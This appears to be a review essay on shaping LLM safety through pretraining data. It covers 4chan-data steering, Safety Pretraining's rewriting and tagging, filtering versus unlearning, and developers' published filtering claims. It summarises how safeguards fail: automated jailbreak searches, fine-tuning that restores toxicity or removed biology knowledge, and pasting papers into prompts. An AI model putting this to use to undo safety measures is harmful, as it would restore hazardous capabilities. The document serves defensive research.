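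The 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after both received the same treatment, whichever one was used. With steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share increased to 10 per cent, then rose again but stayed below the clean model's. DPO worked about equally well at 10 and 15 per cent. These results come from two runs per mixture and one model size, so they are only a rough guide to the best share, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own.

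### The cost of steering

Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, which cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by almost half. It raised the clean model's loss by only 0.28, so comparing the two models at equal steering strength makes the 4chan model look better than it should.

It is fairer to compare the two models at similar loss. The 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the clean model had a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but it had no advantage on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, because the 4chan model was much less toxic on both datasets at nearly the same loss.

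The loss figures also fit poorly with the proposed explanation. If toxicity had a less entangled direction in the 4chan model, steering along it should have done less damage. This isn't decisive, because the same steering setting may have moved the two models' activations by different distances. But Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. In OLMo, they measured how accurately a probe could read toxicity, and a feature can be easy to read while still overlapping with others.

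The experiment also does not show that the posts' toxicity made the model easier to steer. 4chan posts differ from C4 in being short, informal and conversational too. Adding the same amount of polite forum discussion instead would have tested whether informal text alone has this effect.

### Suppressed toxicity

Steering suppresses toxicity without changing the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without steering. The unsteered 4chan model is more toxic than the clean one, so a developer who published its weights would be releasing a more toxic model. DPO does change the weights, but that alone doesn't show that it removed the model's ability to produce toxic text.

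Li and colleagues ran one test of robustness, an automated search for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the search succeeded on 80 per cent of 200 requests to the clean model and 82 per cent of those to the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46 and 38.5 per cent. The sampling error on that 7.5-point difference is about 5 points, so chance could explain much of it. The 4chan model was also more damaged than the clean model at this setting, and a damaged model may fail to comply because it writes badly.

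They did not test how easily the models relearn toxicity. They had already applied DPO to models pretrained on different shares of 4chan data, so the obvious next step would be to fine-tune those models on ordinary text, then on a little toxic text, and record how quickly toxicity returned. If it returned sooner in the models pretrained on more 4chan data, the extra toxic text would have made the propensity easier both to suppress and to restore.

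### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

A developer can also let a model learn about harmful text without training it on the original. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and kept those that scored 0. A Llama model rewrote those scoring 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. For example, it turned a caption on a photograph of a lynching into a parent's conversation with a child about racism. It turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into educational articles about why such requests are wrong.

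For the last measure, tagging, the researchers inserted a special warning token at 5 per cent of the positions in unsafe passages and nowhere else. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to the warning token.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them all the same kind of safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards. From the third row onwards, each row adds one measure to those in the row above.

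| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags and the search procedure | about 8% |

Filtering alone gave a slightly worse result than no filtering. Rewriting then lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and moral education lowered it by another 5.1. Moral education brought the smallest of these three reductions, although Maini and colleagues describe it as bringing the largest gain. It might have had a larger effect if they had added it earlier, when there was more left to improve. The final drop reflects both the tags and a different way of generating text. Adding the tags only after pretraining left the rate at about 30 per cent, so the model had to see them during pretraining.

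Before the mathematics fine-tuning, compliance was near zero in all the safety-trained models. The effect of their different pretraining became visible only after further training on something else, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments on early exposure.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a harsher test than fine-tuning on mathematics. They fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model from this project on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant on average, and not consistently. They were also considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing worked examples of compliance. The same team's biology filter had held up far better against fine-tuning than the post-training methods they compared it with.

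### Precise knowledge and propensities

To reconcile these results, O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering protects against precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, but not against propensities. A model that has never read a virology paper must learn thousands of facts to become useful on the subject, whereas one that has read little abuse still knows the words, the grammar and what people find hurtful. It can already write abusive text, and a few examples may be enough to make it start.

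The hypothesis rests on a loose comparison. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, while the models from *Safety Pretraining* had 1.7 billion parameters and were instruction-tuned. The filters, fine-tuning data and scoring also differed. The graders of harmful answers also considered whether the answers would work, so their scores reflect a model's knowledge as well as its willingness to answer.

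In both the 4chan and the C4 experiments, models trained on cleaner text wrote less toxic text when nobody intervened, so saying that filtering "fails for propensities" is also too strong. But filtering did not make the remaining toxicity easier to suppress, and in the one direct test it added little resistance to fine-tuning.

It seems unnecessary for the knowledge to come from few documents. Filtering out medicine worked in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, even though medicine was spread through a large part of the corpus. Korean made up half the corpus in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and the oracle trained without it was slow to learn it. In both cases, as with virology, the rest of the corpus offers little help in rebuilding what is missing. Abuse is different because ordinary text contains nearly everything a model needs to produce it.

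Rathi and Radford offer a rival explanation based on vocabulary. If a token-filtered model refuses medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words, it can't do the same with toxic text. This can also explain why document filtering did worse than token filtering in their refusal test, since the documents it keeps still contain many medical words. The distinction between knowledge and propensities predicts no such difference. But Rathi and Radford did not filter toxic text, so their explanation of the toxicity results is an inference.

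The two accounts mostly concern different outcomes, namely how fast a behaviour returns and how well a model can learn to refuse it. But they make different predictions about refusal when a propensity has its own vocabulary, such as answering in an invented slang, or when precise knowledge uses everyday words, such as which of a fictional town's residents are related. If familiar words are the obstacle, a model trained without the slang should easily learn to refuse to use it, and a model trained without the family ties should struggle to refuse questions about them. If the obstacle is that propensities need no precise knowledge, the opposite should happen. None of the studies here has tested either case.

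### Tests from 2026

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to add the rewritten, refusal and tagged text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They started with safe text only and added the other material after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the run, or never.

At the end of pretraining, with ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text complied with harmful prompts more often than any other model. The safest models were those that had the material added after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. With the search procedure that avoids the warning token, adding it from the start worked best, and probes also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in those models. Safety did not rise steadily with the amount of added material, so timing probably matters as well as quantity.

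This supports the earlier finding that filtering alone is a poor way to control a propensity, but not independently, because all five researchers had worked on *Safety Pretraining* and reused its data. None of the four schedules used unfiltered text, so the experiment compares filtering with filtering plus other measures. The model trained only on safe text answered 6.0 per cent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7 per cent for the model that had the added material from the start. The rewritten documents may have preserved facts that the filter would have removed.

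Other work has also moved towards adding text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that inserting synthetic documents into pretraining improves a model's alignment with little loss of general ability, apparently without the need to filter the rest of the corpus for alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining data as a way to build safeguards against harmful capabilities and propensities. That is compatible with the hypothesis, because work on pretraining data includes adding and labelling text as well as removing it.

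Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, take tagging much further. Their three-billion-parameter model has a separate input channel for features, from a vocabulary of 844, of the text it is about to write. The model can read this channel while writing, but nothing in the text can alter it. Steering through the channel was stronger than prompting or shifting activations in comparable open models, and it withstood prompts that the researchers had optimised to defeat it. The attacker in those tests controlled only the model's inputs, so they don't show what would happen if someone fine-tuned the weights.

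## Comparing points of intervention, from filtering to post-training

Developers can deal with unwanted knowledge before a model trains on it, during training or afterwards. The table lists the main options in that order. *Revision* here means changing a model that the developer still runs on its own servers, because nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded.

| Option | Labels needed | Extra compute | Damage to wanted abilities | Revision after release | Best relearning result |
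|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplicate or dilute | None | Deduplication saves compute; five times the data takes about five times the compute | None reported | Retrain | Not tested |
| Filter pretraining data | A decision on every document or token | 0.83% for documents; under 10% for tokens | Little on general tests, some in neighbouring subjects | Retrain to remove more; train further to add text back | Still behind the unfiltered model after 305 million tokens |
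| Filter midtraining data only | The same, for much less text | Not reported separately | Not tested | Repeat midtraining | Not tested |
| Localise during training | Document labels, of which some may be missing | 5 or 6% for equal general performance | Neighbouring subjects lose the equivalent of 38% of compute | Switch the chosen subjects on or off | 92 million tokens, level with strict filtering |
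| Unlearn afterwards | A small forget set | A short fine-tuning run | Slight to severe | Repeat at any time | Near guessing on facts left out of the fine-tuning |
| Unlearn and distil | A small forget set | 60 to 80% of retraining, not counting the teacher | MMLU 4.88% lower in a public model | Repeat the distillation | About as slow as an oracle over 500 steps |

The filtering figures come from O'Brien and colleagues and from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the localisation figures from Shilov and colleagues, and the distillation figures from Lee and colleagues. The models differ so much in size and subject that small differences between rows mean little.

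Filtering takes less labelling work than the label column suggests, because a classifier makes nearly all the decisions about individual documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 labelled documents, equal to about 0.05 per cent of the documents in their pretraining corpus. Lee and colleagues needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of their two-billion-token corpus, but the same share of Olmo 3's pretraining text would be 590 million tokens, almost four times the length of the WMDP-Bio forget set. Unlearning avoids the work of running a classifier over the whole corpus and the errors the classifier would make, though a forget set can also have gaps.

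The options differ in how much retraining is needed to correct a mistake. If a developer finds after release that its filter missed a subject, it has to filter the data again and repeat pretraining. If the model learned the subject only in midtraining, repeating that stage would take about 9 per cent of the training tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and under 2 per cent in Olmo 3.

Adding a subject back is easier. Rathi and Radford argue that a developer could train a filtered model on the removed text fairly efficiently and offer the result to trusted users, while an attacker would find the same step expensive. That difference depends partly on who has the text. The removed documents are a ready-made training set for reversing the filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private for that sort of reason.

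### Why the relearning figures don't form a ranking

Document-filtered models needed about 100,000 tokens to catch up on medicine in *DETER* and 85 million to catch up on biology in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, they had still not caught up after 305 million. Comparing each filtered model with an unlearned model from the same study seems fairer, but those ratios also differ between studies.

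| | *Deep Ignorance* | Token-filtering study | Wikipedia experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dual-use biology | Medicine | Biology |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.8 billion | 254 million |
| Rival method | Circuit breaking | RMU | RMU |
| Measure | Test questions | Loss on medical papers | Loss on encyclopedia articles |
| End of fine-tuning | After 305 million tokens | On matching the unfiltered model | On matching the unfiltered model |
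| Advantage of document filtering | More than 10 times | 1.5 times | 6.5 times |

The *stopping rule* affects how to read the first figure. O'Brien and colleagues ended their test after 10,000 steps, before the filtered models had caught up. If a rival method gives way after t steps, the advantage of filtering is therefore

$$\frac{t_{\text{filter}}}{t} > \frac{10{,}000}{t}$$

and any t below 1,000 puts it above ten. The 1.5 in the medical study compares two models that both reached the target. A longer test in *Deep Ignorance* could only have raised its figure, so the stopping rule doesn't explain why it is so much higher.

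The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. The *DETER* results suggest that a filtered model can match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers largely by learning their style. Style helps less on test questions like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

The Wikipedia experiment fits this explanation. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models had already trained on the rest of Wikipedia, so they had little new style to learn from its biology articles. Filtering's advantage over RMU was more than four times as large as in the medical study, which used the same kind of stopping rule.

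The *breadth of the subject* could help or hurt filtering. A broad subject takes longer to learn from scratch, which should favour filtering. But medicine is also scattered through web pages that a document filter keeps. In the same study, token removal beat RMU by a factor of 13, which suggests that this leftover text made the document filter less effective.

*Model size* may also contribute to the difference. In Rathi and Radford's series, the margin between filtering and RMU grew with size, so a model almost four times as large might show a wider margin. But size can't be the main cause of the differences across all three studies, because the smallest models had the middle ratio.

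The choice of *rival method* is unlikely to explain the difference in results. Both teams justify their choice by citing the same 2025 benchmark by Che and others. O'Brien and colleagues say circuit breaking was the most tamper-resistant method in it, while Rathi and Radford say RMU had the best trade-off or close to it. A stronger rival method should have made filtering look worse in *Deep Ignorance*, unless circuit breaking worked badly on those models.

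The teams also fine-tuned their models differently. Rathi and Radford picked the learning rate that brought each model to the target fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned every model the same way and averaged four runs. If that method worked better on the circuit-broken models than on the filtered ones, it would have inflated the advantage of filtering. The *Deep Ignorance* models are public, so anyone could repeat the fine-tuning with a tuned learning rate and record both the loss on biology papers and the scores on questions. If filtering's advantage were much smaller by loss than by question scores, the choice of measure would be the main reason for the disagreement.

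### A developer publishing a model, worried about one field of biology

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model with seven billion parameters and is worried about one narrow field of virology. The revision column doesn't apply here, since the developer will lose control of the weights. People who download the model will fine-tune it, most of them for harmless reasons. The developer therefore can't rely on unlearning alone, because circuit-broken models regained their biology knowledge even when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

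Filtering only the midtraining data would probably come too late, since the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model seems to have learned most of the tested biology before that stage. The developer should therefore filter both the pretraining and midtraining data.

The harder decision is how much knowledge of related biology to give up. In *Deep Ignorance*, the mildest filter had more than half of the strong filter's effect and removed far fewer documents. An average over general benchmarks could hide a loss of ordinary biology knowledge, so the developer should test that knowledge separately. O'Brien and colleagues did this with the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU.

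Localisation is the alternative if the developer doesn't trust its labels. The developer would delete the virology parameters before publication and could keep a full version for its own use. But the tests with missing labels only go up to 400 million parameters, so relying on localisation at seven billion would be risky. The developer also couldn't safely filter out the obvious virology first and localise only the doubtful remainder, because filtering would remove the clearly labelled text that absorption seems to need to build features in the removable parameters.

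If the model already exists, unlearning followed by distillation is the closest substitute for retraining. It would take most of the compute of a new pretraining run, and the results that came close to an oracle are from models with 100 million parameters. With so much compute required, a developer might reasonably filter the data and retrain instead, unless it was going to distil the model anyway.

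Whichever option the developer chooses, people can still paste virology papers into the prompt. No defence in *Deep Ignorance* withstood this attack when it was combined with fine-tuning, so the developer also has to decide whether a model that can read such papers is safe to publish at all, which the table does not cover.

### A provider asked to delete a personal fact

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, and a woman asks the company to delete her home address, which thousands of web pages repeat. Because the company keeps the weights, it can block the address in the chatbot's output straight away and improve on that later. The block protects her from ordinary users but doesn't delete the address from the model.

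The company can find most of the pages by searching its corpus for the woman's name near the street name. Changing the current model is harder, because the address is widely repeated and often appears in the same sentence as details the model should keep. The company should also test with more than direct questions, for example by giving the model most of a page about her and seeing whether it completes the address. Relearning matters less here than for a published model, unless the company lets customers fine-tune the chatbot.

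Localisation helps little, because the company could not have reserved parameters for someone it had never heard of. Distilling a model just to remove one address would take far too much compute. But a company that regularly distils its large models into smaller ones could unlearn a batch of addresses in the teacher before distilling, provided it checks that the teacher no longer gives them unusually high probability.

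Filtering makes the most difference to the *next* model. Suppose 10,000 pages give the address and the search finds 99 per cent of them, leaving 100. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 100 copies are the same share as about 8 in Hubble's larger one. Hubble's 8B model showed clear signs of memorising biographies with 4 copies and strong memorisation of those with 16. If the search finds 99.9 per cent, the 10 remaining copies correspond to fewer than one in Hubble, where a single copy had almost no effect. These comparisons are optimistic, because a larger model would memorise more from the same share.

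Deduplication can remove exact copies before the search begins, but not reworded ones. Diluting the corpus would take far more compute than searching it.

### What developers say they filter

The most detailed account from a large AI company is by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They worked at Anthropic on removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They pretrained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, one filtered and one not, and tested them on WMDP questions. The filter lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing scores 25. The team describes this as a 33 per cent reduction, measured relative to guessing:

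$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Each score has an error of 0.4 points, so the reduction is uncertain by about 6 percentage points. By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a reduction of 50 per cent on the corrected multiple-choice questions and 84 per cent on the cloze test. The questions and models differ, so these figures don't show that one filter was better. The unfiltered Anthropic model also scored less than 9 points above guessing, which left little room to see an effect.

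At their chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, prose, code, or school and college science. Mathematics results were noisier across thresholds.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, was the best classifier on their test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. They used the small model to scan the corpus and tried Sonnet as a second check, but filtering with both unexpectedly raised the WMDP score slightly. The test documents were machine-written answers to exam questions, and the team suspects that they differed too much from real web pages. A developer who reports only its classifier's accuracy may therefore reveal little about how the filter affects the model.

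Chen and colleagues give no figure for how much text the filter removed, and they leave resistance to fine-tuning for future work. Their experiment therefore provides no data for the last column of the table.

OpenAI's published accounts are shorter. In the model card for its open-weight *gpt-oss* models, the company describes filtering harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data with the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of fine-tuning these models for harm, adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. That is much milder than filtering out a subject, since a model can still learn much of the same material from the remaining half.

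Google's report on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, also mentions filtering for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues list it with documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and note that none gives precise details of what, how and how much the company filtered, or how it judged success. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, blames the lack of detail on competition and copyright concerns. She told Fortune, in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), that the large companies could easily afford such filtering, but added, "who knows if they do it".

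The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5* briefly describes "advanced data filtering processes" that reduce the amount of personal information in the training data. To apply this to the address example, the woman would need to know what share of addresses the filter catches.

Documents from 2026 describe filtering in equally general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The system card for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists deduplication and classification among the company's methods. Neither description specifies which subjects the company targeted or how much it removed.

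Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Filtering can't account for this difference because the underlying model is the same, so any dual-use biology that Mythos 5.1 learned in training is also in the model behind Fable 5.1. Unlike a developer who publishes weights, Anthropic runs the model itself, so it can tighten or relax those safeguards after release.
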